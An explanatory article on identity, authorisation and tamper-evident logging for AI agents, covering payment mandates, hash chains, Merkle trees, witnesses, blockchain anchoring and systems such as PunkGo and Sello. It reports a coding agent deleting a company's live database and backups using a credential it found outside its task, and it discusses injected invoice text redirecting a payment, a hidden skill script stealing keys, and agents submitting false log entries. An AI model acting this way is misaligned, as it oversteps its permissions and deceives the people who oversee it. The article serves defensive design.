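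Merchants and payment companies return signed receipts. In a dispute, the receipts and the mandates can together serve as evidence of what each party was shown. AP2 does not cover the procedure for settling disputes or delegation from one shopping agent to another.

In the plumber's case, an open mandate naming the plumber as the only permitted merchant could stop the theft, because the thief cannot sign a checkout document with the plumber's key. An emailed invoice with an account number has no such signature, so Maria gets this protection only if the plumber uses the protocol too.

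### The PocketOS deletion

Narrow permissions do little good if the agent can find a broader credential. An agent found one at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PC Gamer quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying the agent encountered a "credential mismatch".

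The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. With one request, it deleted the live database and the backups attached to the same volume. The heise online article *AI agent deletes data* reports that the most recent remaining backup was three months old, although PC Gamer says the incident ended well thanks to Railway's help. These details come largely from Crane, who blamed both Cursor and Railway.

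Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Railway did not warn during setup that the token also worked for every other operation, including deleting volumes.

A token restricted to domain settings would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do. PocketOS could not impose that restriction alone, because Railway decides what Railway tokens allow. A token that expired after an hour would probably have helped too, since it would usually be useless by the time an agent found it in an old file. It would not have helped if somebody had created the token less than an hour before the agent found it.

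Proof of possession would have worked only if the agent had been unable to use the matching private key. Giving the agent its own identity and a grant limited to staging would not have helped by itself, because the agent could still have presented the token it found. The company would also have had to keep that token out of the agent's reach, for example with a sandbox that hides credential files. Even then, it would have been sensible to keep backups under a separate credential in case someone overlooked a token.

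### NIST's project

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes demonstrating how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action to a person's authorisation.

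The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed the August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which bear directly on cases like PocketOS. The guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). NCCoE is still planning the demonstration and invites further comments on the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

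The project focuses on agents inside organisations and initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Maria's agent is external from a bank's point of view. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that consumer cases are harder, because a company has little control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer whose password it has. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

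### What makes it the same agent

Grant A names the invoice agent's public key as its holder, but the key can stay the same while the agent using it changes. The developer may replace the model, Maria may rewrite the standing instructions, and the agent's memory grows with every task.

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process, which is one running copy of a program. Two instances of the same model may deserve different treatment, for example because only one has read the thief's invoice. Flanagan reports that engineers at a recent IETF meeting discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

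The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving an agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of its current code and model, with a fresh check at every critical operation. This would expose a substituted model or an altered harness, but not the effect of the injected line in the invoice, because that line changes only the agent's context.

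If the agent's identity included its context, Maria's grant would lapse before the payment, because the context grows with every tool call. It seems more practical to require a new grant when the code, model or standing instructions change, and only to record changes in memory. But if an agent keeps its memory between tasks, an injected instruction could survive there and influence the agent under a valid new grant.

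### Registries and anonymity

Grants help a service that deals with an agent directly, but someone harmed by an unknown agent needs a way to find out who is behind it. Chan and colleagues compare this to license plates, which link a car to its driver through a registry. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that government agencies have no unified system for them.

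*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) illustrates the need with an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. It was not clear that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations came together. The traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

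The main objection is that such links threaten anonymity. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the links could expose people to harassment, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas. Leaked records could also help attackers choose targets. Flanagan worries about services combining what they know about one person's agents. An agent's instructions might reveal much more than visits to airline websites do, including that its owner has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview they are hiding from their current employer.

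Chan and colleagues reply that linking an identity to an agent does not require publishing it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when justified, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. A credential could also show only that a real person is responsible. They add that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* similarly proposes that an affected party ask the vendor to trace a particular interaction, so that agents need not always disclose their operators.

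Another reply is to give the same agent a different identifier for each service, as South and colleagues mention, or for each session, as the PAP draft does. Services then cannot easily combine their records. But Chan and colleagues want agent IDs partly so that investigators can connect harm across several services and trace sub-agents to the agent that started them. If identifiers change, only the intermediary can make those connections, so both privacy and accountability depend on its honesty and security. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds.

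A registry also works best on operators who aren't trying to hide. It could have shortened the Hugging Face investigation because OpenAI was looking for the cause too. A fraudster can use a stolen ID or none at all, and if services respond by turning away every unregistered agent, honest users lose their anonymity. Requiring identification is therefore most justified when the action is consequential and the service already knows its customers. Maria gives up little privacy when her agent identifies itself to her bank, but a website has no comparable reason to learn her name if the agent only reads it.

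## Records that show when they have been altered

With a grant and a signed order, the bank can log that the invoice agent paid 180 euros on Maria's authority. Whoever keeps that log can still change the account number or delete the entry before a court sees it. A log is tamper-evident if a person who checks it can detect any later change to an entry.

Tamper resistance, a different property, means the log is hard or impossible to change. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, points out that cryptography cannot stop anyone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

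Tamper evidence does not keep a log secret or ensure that its entries are true. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) leaves secrecy to encryption. Tampering is also detected only if someone checks the log.

### What agents record by default

Claude Code's plain-text session file is not tamper-evident. If someone replaces the account number in it, the edited file will look as if it had always contained the new one.

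The operating system's own records have a similar weakness. Linux's audit service, auditd, logs programs' requests to the kernel in plain-text files, which Zhang notes an administrator can silently edit. The entries also show only which files were opened and which programs were started, not which of the agent's actions caused them.

Companies often use tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse to record an agent's prompts and tool calls for debugging. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that these tools rely on the operator being honest, because the same party produces the records, reads them and can change them. Trusting the operator is reasonable when looking for a bug, but not when settling a dispute that involves the operator.

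### Signing the entries

The simplest improvement is for the harness to sign each entry. Anyone who lacks the private key then cannot change the account number without invalidating the signature. They can still delete the whole entry, because the signatures on the others remain valid. Numbering the entries would reveal deletions from the middle of the log, but not from the end.

The key is also usually on the same machine as the log, so an intruder who takes over the machine can alter old entries and sign them again. In 1997 Bellare and Yee proposed changing the key over time so that an intruder who obtains today's key still cannot alter yesterday's entries undetected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining this property.

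Schneier and Kelsey's version starts with a secret key A₀ that the logging machine shares with a trusted server. For each entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without that key. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds A₁₀₀ cannot work out A₉₉ or forge the code on entry 99. The trusted server has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every code.

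This protects only entries made before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder controls what the machine logs. The design also assumes the log's owner is honest until the break-in, since an owner who secretly kept a copy of A₀ could produce valid codes for a different history.

### Hash chains

To make deletions and swaps detectable, each entry has to depend on the ones before it. Schneier and Kelsey did this with a hash chain. In its basic form, the log keeper combines each new entry Xᵢ with the previous hash:

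Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. The latest hash, called the head, depends on every entry so far. If someone changes entry 3 in a log of eight, C₃ no longer matches, and neither do the five hashes after it.

*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, keeps a chain of this kind for agents. It writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. To compute a record's hash, it adds the previous record's hash to the record, converts the result to a standard form and applies SHA-256. Without the standard form, two programs that wrote the same record with its fields in a different order would get different hashes. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash.

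A hash protects only the data that goes into it. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an internet draft that expired in September, specifies a chain in which each row's hash covers seven fields: the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. The hash does not cover the tool's inputs and outputs, which are also in the row. Someone could therefore replace the thief's account number with the plumber's in the record of a payment, and the check would still pass. The optional signature would not help, because it covers only those hashes. Stone nevertheless claims that a change to any field is detectable.

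An AIVS file also includes the script for checking it. A forger could replace that script too, so a careful recipient would use a separate copy. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another draft, describes at least seven other proposals for signed or chained records of what agents do.

Even a chain that covers every field does not protect its last entry, because no later hash depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted events at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000, the chain revealed the change at every position except the very end. Intruders have good reason to target the end of a log because it contains the traces of their break-in. Ma and Tsudik call deleting entries from the end a truncation attack, and show that it works against both Bellare and Yee's scheme and Schneier and Kelsey's if the trusted server has not yet received those entries.

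Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a chain with a known head, a verifier needs data for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculate that this might take 800 megabytes for a random entry in a log of 80 million. Their tree-based design needs about 3 kilobytes for the same check.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash, called the root, remains. Like the head of a chain, the root depends on every entry.

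The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular website, and an impostor who obtains one for a bank's address can pose as the bank. The bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. Browsers can refuse certificates that are missing from the logs, so the companies that issue certificates have a strong reason to log every one.

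Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the two kinds of hash in the tree, one for entries (the leaves) and one for pairs of hashes:

leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

inner hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. Without them, a forger could join two hashes from inside the tree and pass the result off as an entry, because hashing it as an entry would give the same value as hashing the pair.

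### An eight-entry log

Suppose the log of the invoice task has these entries:

```
1  Maria asks the agent to pay the plumber
2  the agent searches the mailbox
3  the agent saves the invoice
4  the agent reads the invoice
5  Maria approves the payment
6  the agent sends 180 euros to an account
7  the bank returns a receipt
8  the agent reports that it has paid
```

The log keeper computes the leaf hashes h1 to h8 and combines them in pairs. In the diagram, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and h1234 is the hash of h12 and h34.

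```
                    root
               /            \
          h1234              h5678
         /     \            /     \
      h12       h34      h56       h78
      / \       / \      / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

If the bank has the root, the keeper can prove to it that entry 6 is in the log without sending the other seven entries. This inclusion proof consists of the hashes that the bank cannot compute itself: h5, h78 and h1234. The bank combines them with entry 6:

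```
h6    = H(0x00 ‖ entry 6)
h56   = H(0x01 ‖ h5 ‖ h6)
h5678 = H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78)
root  = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the result matches the root it already has, entry 6 was in the log when the keeper computed that root. If the keeper has since changed the account number, h6 and every hash above it will be different.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with exactly the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the bank stored the root when the log had only six entries. Certificate Transparency splits a tree at the largest power of two below its size, here four, so the old root combined the first four entries with the other two:

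old root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ h56)

The keeper now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The bank uses the first two to recompute the old root, and all three to compute the new one:

new root = H(0x01 ‖ h1234 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ h56 ‖ h78))

If both match, the keeper has added entries 7 and 8 without touching the first six.

### Why 10,000 entries need 14 hashes

Each hash in an inclusion proof takes the verifier up one level of the tree, and each level can cover twice as many entries as the one below. Thirteen levels cover at most 2¹³ = 8,192 entries and fourteen cover up to 16,384, so a proof for a log of 10,000 entries needs up to 14 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 448 bytes, the size Zhang measured. Some proofs are shorter because the tree is not full, and the last sixteen entries need only eight hashes each. A proof for a log of a million entries would need up to 20 hashes.

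Crosby and Wallach also show how to search such a log without trusting its keeper. Each point in the tree can carry information about the entries below it, such as the largest payment among them, and the hashes cover this information too. If an auditor requests all payments above 100 euros, the keeper can skip any branch whose largest payment is 100 euros or less and prove that it has left out no matching entry. The keeper has to choose which information to include when it creates the log.

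### When the keeper rebuilds the log

A keeper can remove entry 5, Maria's approval, by deleting it, renumbering the later entries, recomputing every hash and signing the new root. The new log passes every check, because the keeper has the signing key and hashing requires no secret.

The documentation for *halo-record* acknowledges part of this. It says that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, but not that the records are complete, because the operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain". When brian_kuan presented the package on *Show HN*, readers asked why the operator could not also edit or reorder the records and re-seal the chain. They were right, because without an outside copy of the head, the chain offers no protection against any change by the operator.

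It may not offer much protection against the agent either, because *halo-record* runs inside the agent's own process and uses no secret key. An agent that can write to the file can also rebuild the chain. In the package's demonstration, users can delete a line and see the change flagged in the report, but this tests only a careless edit, in which the chain isn't rebuilt.

A keeper can also maintain two versions of a log and show each to a different person, which is known as forking or equivocation. An operator might show the bank a log in which Maria approved the payment, and show Maria one in which the agent never asked. Each log is consistent by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this in Certificate Transparency, but their specification does not include the remedy. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their simulated log at ten positions, and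 neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of the forks.

### Witnesses

A witness is a party outside the keeper's control that stores or signs the log's current summary value. For *halo-record*, the witness stores two numbers, the count of records and the hash at the head of the chain. Suppose it stored 6 and C₆ right after the payment. If the operator later deletes Maria's approval and rebuilds the chain, the sixth hash will no longer match C₆. If the operator instead cuts off the end of the log, the count will be too low.

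The witness receives none of the records' contents, which keeps its workload small and protects Maria's privacy, but also leaves it unable to restore a deleted entry. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* adds that a witness the operator runs proves nothing to the operator's customers. The customers need a witness they have their own reasons to trust.

A verifier needs all the records up to that point to compare a chain with the witness's numbers. With a Merkle tree, the witness can request a consistency proof each time and refuse to sign a root that does not extend the previous one. Crosby and Wallach add that the people who submit entries should pass the roots they receive to several auditors, who compare them. If the operator has shown Maria and the bank different logs, no consistency proof can connect the two roots, and the auditors can detect the difference as long as at least one honest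 auditor receives both.

People who distrust each other can also act as each other's witnesses. Schneier and Kelsey describe pairs of machines that send each other the current head of their chains. Maria's agent could include its log's root in the payment order, and the bank could store this root in its own log and repeat it in a signed receipt. If Maria later rewrote entries from before the payment, her log would no longer match the root the bank had stored, and the signed receipt would prevent the bank from denying that it had received that root. If Maria and the bank later colluded against somebody else, the exchange would not protect that person.

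A witness protects only entries made before the last value it stored. If the harness contacts a witness once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to remove an entry. Kuan argues that customers will notice if an operator skips a scheduled report to the witness, but this requires a fixed schedule and customers who check it.

Certificate Transparency's entries are public, so a bank can search them for certificates in its own name. Agents' logs are mostly private, as Maria's mail searches and payments are. A witness who receives only hashes can detect a rewritten log but not a payment to the wrong person. To find that payment, someone with access to the entries has to read them.

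### Anchoring in a blockchain

Maria, the operator and the bank may not be able to agree on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose using a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Storing a log's summary value there is called anchoring.

Their system, the Agent Flight Recorder, chains the events and groups them into batches called epochs. For each epoch t, it builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and combines this with the value for the epoch before:

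Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then sends the 32-byte value Rₜ and a reference to the previous value to the blockchain, but not the events themselves. A verifier who receives an event and its proof can compute Rₜ and compare it with the value on the blockchain. With anchoring on, the system detected all ten forks because every forked epoch's value differed from the one on the blockchain.

Smaller epochs leave less time for undetected changes but require more blockchain transactions. The table shows the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. A layer-2 network is a cheaper blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

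| Events per epoch | Time before anchoring | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each transaction used on a test network, then estimated dollar costs from assumed fees and an Ether price of $2,500. Real fees vary a lot, but the layer-2 costs are low enough that even a tenfold increase would rarely matter.

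Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed an epoch, which required the system to prepare a signed transaction. Most of these measurements used simulated events. A replay of five real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, but the sessions contained only 38 events in total.

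The paper compares anchoring with signed summaries, transparency logs and timestamping services, and concludes that only a public blockchain removes the need for the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. The parties must still agree on which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and a verifier has to get that information from the operator, who publishes it separately. An operator could secretly run two recorders under two accounts and later reveal only the more convenient one, unless the other parties had noted the account beforehand.

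Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only in some cases. They think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and suggest that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already share an auditor. Maria and her bank would probably do better to exchange signed roots.

### PunkGo

In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Laws on logging tend to be written for cases where a company keeps the log, but there may be no such company when an agent runs on a laptop. Zhang's system, PunkGo, combines a Merkle tree log, permissions and human approval in one program. Zhang calls it a kernel, but it runs as an ordinary program on top of the operating system.

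PunkGo sorts actions into four types: observing, creating, changing and executing. Each agent has a list of targets it may affect and a budget of "energy", an allowance that limits how much it can do. Observing is free, while executing a command costs at least 25 units. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo goes through seven steps:

1. Validate: check that the agent is active and that its permissions cover the action.
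2. Quote: calculate the energy cost.
3. Reserve: set that amount aside from the budget.
4. Validate the payload: check that the required details are present and in the right format.
5. Settle: deduct the cost.
6. Append: add an entry to the log and update the Merkle tree.
7. Receipt: return the entry's identifier, position and hash.

The owner can also set rules that hold certain actions until a person approves them. When an action matches such a rule, PunkGo reserves the energy, logs the request and waits, while the agent can continue with other work. If the owner approves, PunkGo runs the action through the steps again, because the agent's permissions may have changed since the request. If the owner refuses or does not answer within a set time, the agent loses 20% of the reserved energy. This penalty is meant to discourage agents from flooding the owner with requests.

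PunkGo records actions but does not carry them out, which leaves a gap in this mechanism. An agent that submits a command must include the command's exit code and a hash of its output, so the command has already run before PunkGo can hold anything. A hold can stop the payment to the thief only if the harness checks with PunkGo before sending the money. Zhang leaves confining the agent to other software.

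Zhang states five invariants, which are properties that should hold at all times, and tested each one:

| Invariant | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Existing entries never change | Editing the third of five entries directly in the database made its proof fail |
| Completeness | Every permitted action with enough energy gets an entry | All 15 permitted actions had entries; the 5 forbidden ones did not |
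| Integrity | The root always matches the log | A separate verifier accepted all 10 inclusion proofs, and a consistency proof from 10 to 15 entries passed |
| Boundary enforcement | No action outside an agent's permissions goes through | All 7 cases came out as expected |
| Energy conservation | No budget falls below zero | With 100 units and a cost of 15, six changes went through and PunkGo refused the seventh |

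PunkGo passed every test, but these are small checks that the program works as designed, and they barely test it against a determined attacker. In the append-only test, Zhang edited one entry and compared it with the original root. An attacker who also rebuilt the tree and replaced the root would have passed the same check. The arguments for the invariants are proof sketches, which no computer has verified, and they assume that PunkGo's code is correct.

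The completeness invariant covers only actions that an agent submits and PunkGo accepts. Refused actions leave no entry, although security logs normally include them because repeated refusals can reveal an attack. Zhang argues that every attempt uses energy, so an agent cannot keep probing for long. But PunkGo refuses a forbidden action at the first step, before it calculates the energy required, so these attempts appear to use none. Zhang suggests logging refusals as an optional extension.

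On a fast desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to process an observation and about 1.3 milliseconds for other types of action, and it handled roughly 400 actions a second. This is ample for a personal agent, which Zhang expects to take at most a few thousand actions a day. But the throughput tests started with an empty log and lasted only five seconds, so no log grew beyond about 2,250 entries. PunkGo loads all earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry, and a test with 100,000 entries was too slow to finish. At 1,000 actions a day, an owner's log would reach that size in just over three months. Zhang considers the slowdown fixable because the method needs only a few of those hashes.

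PunkGo does not defend against someone with root access (full administrative control of the machine). If its database is under the same account as the agent, the agent might be able to rebuild the log without root access, so the owner should run PunkGo and the agent under separate accounts or keep the agent in a sandbox.

Zhang proposes secure hardware and outside anchoring as remedies. PunkGo can already export signed roots in a standard format, but it does not yet send them to anyone. If Maria's copy sent its root to the bank with every payment order, even she could not rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed, though she could still have had false entries recorded in the first place.

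## Records that leave nothing out and say what happened

Maria's agent could pay the thief and then submit a log entry with the plumber's account number, or submit no entry. The false entry would get a valid inclusion proof like any other, and nobody would ask for a proof of an entry that does not exist. A useful record must therefore also be truthful, meaning that every entry describes something that happened, and complete, meaning that it includes every action that belongs in it.

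Let H be the set of actions that took place and that the log is supposed to cover, and let R be the set of actions that its entries describe.

complete: H ⊆ R

truthful: R ⊆ H

An entry with the wrong account number violates both conditions, because R omits the real payment and includes one that never happened. Tamper evidence can show that R has not changed since somebody stored the root, but not whether R matches H.

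*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Suppose an operator claims that its agent never broke a rule, and supplies signed, chained log entries whose checkpoints an outside party has stored. If the operator left out the one action that broke the rule, the entries and checkpoints would be the same as if the action had never happened, so no test of them can tell the two cases apart. An authenticated record of one action can be enough to refute the claim, but only independent records that would have exposed any violation can support it. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

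An entry can also be true but not detailed enough to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the record, from fidelity, whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that records a call to `pay` without the account number covers the payment but doesn't show who received it.

### How a false report becomes permanent

PunkGo logs commands that agents have already run, so it depends on what they report. It checks that each hash in a report has the right format, but not that the hash matches any real content. An agent could make up a 64-character hash, or run one command and report another. If the agent is allowed to take the reported action, PunkGo appends the false entry and protects it as well as it would a true one.

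Zhang defends this as deliberate and compares it to Certificate Transparency, whose logs also accept certificates without checking that their contents are correct. The comparison is only partly convincing. A certificate log contains the certificate that browsers will receive, so an impostor cannot log one certificate and use another. A PunkGo entry only describes a command, and nothing ties that description to the command that ran.

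The entry is still good evidence of who reported what, and when. If Maria can show from another source that the money went elsewhere, the permanent record of the false report counts against the agent. Zhang suggests checking reports against the operating system's records in future, but considers matching the two a separate research problem.

### Who writes the record

The agent is only one possible author, and the others differ in what they can record and in who could falsify the result.

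| Author | Can record | Misses | Who could omit or invent entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its tool calls and stated reasons | What the programs it starts do | The agent, including one that follows injected text |
| Harness | Every tool call it carries out, with the result | What a command does once it has started | The operator, or an agent that can modify the harness |
| Gateway | Calls to the tools behind it | Anything that takes another route | Whoever runs the gateway |
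| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, hosts contacted | Purpose, and the content of encrypted traffic | An administrator of the machine |
| Service | Requests it received and how it responded | Everything that happens elsewhere | The service |

A harness can record tool calls more reliably than the agent because it makes the calls itself. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a wrapper that hashes each call's arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. A separate service creates a receipt by signing both hashes together with the tool's name and the time. The agent therefore cannot make one payment through the wrapper and report another without contradicting the receipt. Simpler programs and models, called audit agents, compare the receipts and the agent's outputs with a machine-readable statement of what the owner wants. If something looks wrong, the system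 can require an explanation from the agent, block its tools or pause it.

Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes. Detecting a violation took 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 for simple log monitoring, which may be too slow to stop a bank transfer. In 85% of episodes, the agent's actions could be reconstructed perfectly from the receipts. These figures are rough, because the paper's text and its results table differ on several measures, including the false-alarm rate (under 7% in one and 9% in the other). The 85% also fits poorly with Gupta's claim that an agent "cannot perform an undetected operation". That would require every action to pass through the wrapper, and even then a command that starts a script produces only one receipt.

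The operator can also falsify a harness's record. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach et al., 2025) points out that whoever hosts an agent can tamper with its model, inputs and outputs. A gateway run by somebody else avoids this problem but may record very little. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a proposal for a proxy between agents and MCP tools, records the tool's name, the decision and the time, and leaves out sensitive parameters. A receipt with only those fields would not show who received a payment.

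### What a hidden script leaves behind

Records from the operating system can expose what a script does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls, or requests to the kernel, made by the agent and every program it starts. In one example, an attacker has modified a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attacker's new instruction is to run `sync_cache.sh`, which uploads the user's private login keys and then runs the check that the task expects.

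The agent's log contains a single command that finished without an error. The system calls show that a program opened the private key file and then connected to `drop.example.net`. Harmless steps can also look different at this level. In another run, code that the agent's log recorded as a single action connected 35 times to a database of publications.

Bühler and colleagues tested five kinds of attack through hidden scripts, running each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. Fixed rules, such as one against opening private keys, flagged 14 of these and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. In all four missed attacks, the script added an attacker's address to a project's version-control settings. That change stayed inside the permitted folder, and no rule covered it. Monitoring did not measurably slow the agent, but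 with ten runs per setting, the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

Bühler and colleagues describe their evidence as complete at the boundary of the operating system, meaning that it includes every program started, file opened and host contacted. Their fuller logs omit most operations on files that are already open, so they do not contain the bytes a program sent. For a bank payment, the logs would include the connection to the bank but not the payee or the amount.

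### Recording an action before it runs

An honest recorder can still leave a gap if it writes too late. Suppose the harness logs a payment only when the bank replies, and the laptop crashes after the bank has accepted the order but before the reply arrives. The payment goes through, but the log has no entry for it. To prevent this, the harness can write an entry first, wait until it is safely stored, and only then send the order. After a crash, Maria would find an entry without a result and know to ask the bank whether the money had left. The harness must also refuse to act when it cannot write to the log, since otherwise anyone who fills up the disk can stop the logging while the agent keeps acting.

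Several people have submitted formats for such records to the IETF as internet drafts. These are individual proposals, not standards. Each expires after six months at most, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. Some build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an architecture for publishing signed statements in independent logs. The IETF published the SCITT architecture itself in June 2026.

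*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires the recorder to mark every entry as written before, during or after the action. Decisions to refuse an action or refer it to a person need an entry beforehand, because a later entry is no evidence that the check came first. In systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, actions that move money, change outside data or delegate work to another agent also need an entry beforehand. A second entry then records the outcome. After a crash, the agent must add an entry documenting the gap.

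A recorder could still write an entry after the action and label it as written before. Sharif forbids this, but a hash chain cannot reveal it. The draft's optional timestamps from an outside authority would help, because they show that an entry existed by a certain time, which an auditor can compare with the time of the bank's receipt.

Sharif's worked example records a transfer of 500 pounds in six entries: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its result, the approval, the payment and the end of the session. The payment entry refers back to the approval, but the approval contains only the amount, not the payee or a hash of the payment order. If Maria approved a payment to the plumber, an operator could therefore link that approval to a payment to the thief, and the trail would still pass the draft's checks. Putting a hash of the complete order in both the approval and payment entries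 would close this gap.

### Separating the recorder from the recorded

Sharif allows agents with no identity, or only a self-signed one, to write their own entries. For other agents, the draft recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway that signs with its own key, because it has no incentive to omit anything. Whether that is true depends on who runs the recorder. In the draft's worked example, the same fictional company owns the agent and the gateway and could alter the output of both, so the record is protected from the agent but not from the company. Sharif also suggests keeping a second, append-only copy that someone else controls and comparing the two every hour or day.

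In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an independent custodian holds the log from the start. The operator's software captures each action and signs a numbered record. The custodian rejects any record that does not follow directly from the one before or that arrives more than five minutes after capture. The draft's first version was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

A gap in the numbering reveals a suppressed record only if the attacker removes one that already has a number. If the capturing software never captures the payment, the next action takes the next number and there is no gap. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppression even if an attacker controlled that software, but the argument fails in this case. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress anything.

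The draft also limits required records to "material" actions, such as transferring money, making contracts, accessing regulated data or making lasting changes to an external system. Deleting a year of lecture notes from a laptop might not qualify, so a log could be complete by the draft's definition and still omit the action the laptop's owner cares about most.

*SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a related draft on recording when AI systems refuse requests, leaves verifiers to check whether the log is complete. It says this check cannot detect a system that bypasses logging entirely.

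### Sello: receipts from the service

Maria's bank is better placed to record the payment than any software on her side, because the bank carries out the transfer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies this idea in a protocol called Sello. Each participating service signs a receipt for every call it receives, so the receipts don't depend on the agent or its operator being honest.

The receipts go into a public log, so the bank has to encrypt them using Maria's public encryption key. If the agent supplied the key separately, it could substitute one of its own and make the receipts unreadable to her. Sello therefore puts the key inside the signed authorisation token, where the agent cannot change it without being detected.

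A payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the bank a payment order and the token.
2. The bank checks the token's signature and takes Maria's public key from it.
3. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied.
5. The bank encrypts the receipt with Maria's key and signs the result with its own.
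6. The bank submits it to a public transparency log with outside witnesses, which returns an inclusion proof.

Maria finds her receipts by computing the hash of the token and searching the log for entries that contain it. For each entry, she checks the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

The standard receipt contains only a hash of the payment order. If Maria has the order from the agent's log, she can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. If someone had changed the log to show the plumber's account, the hashes would not match, but the receipt's hash alone would not give her the thief's account number. The format lets services add their own fields, and a bank should include the payee.

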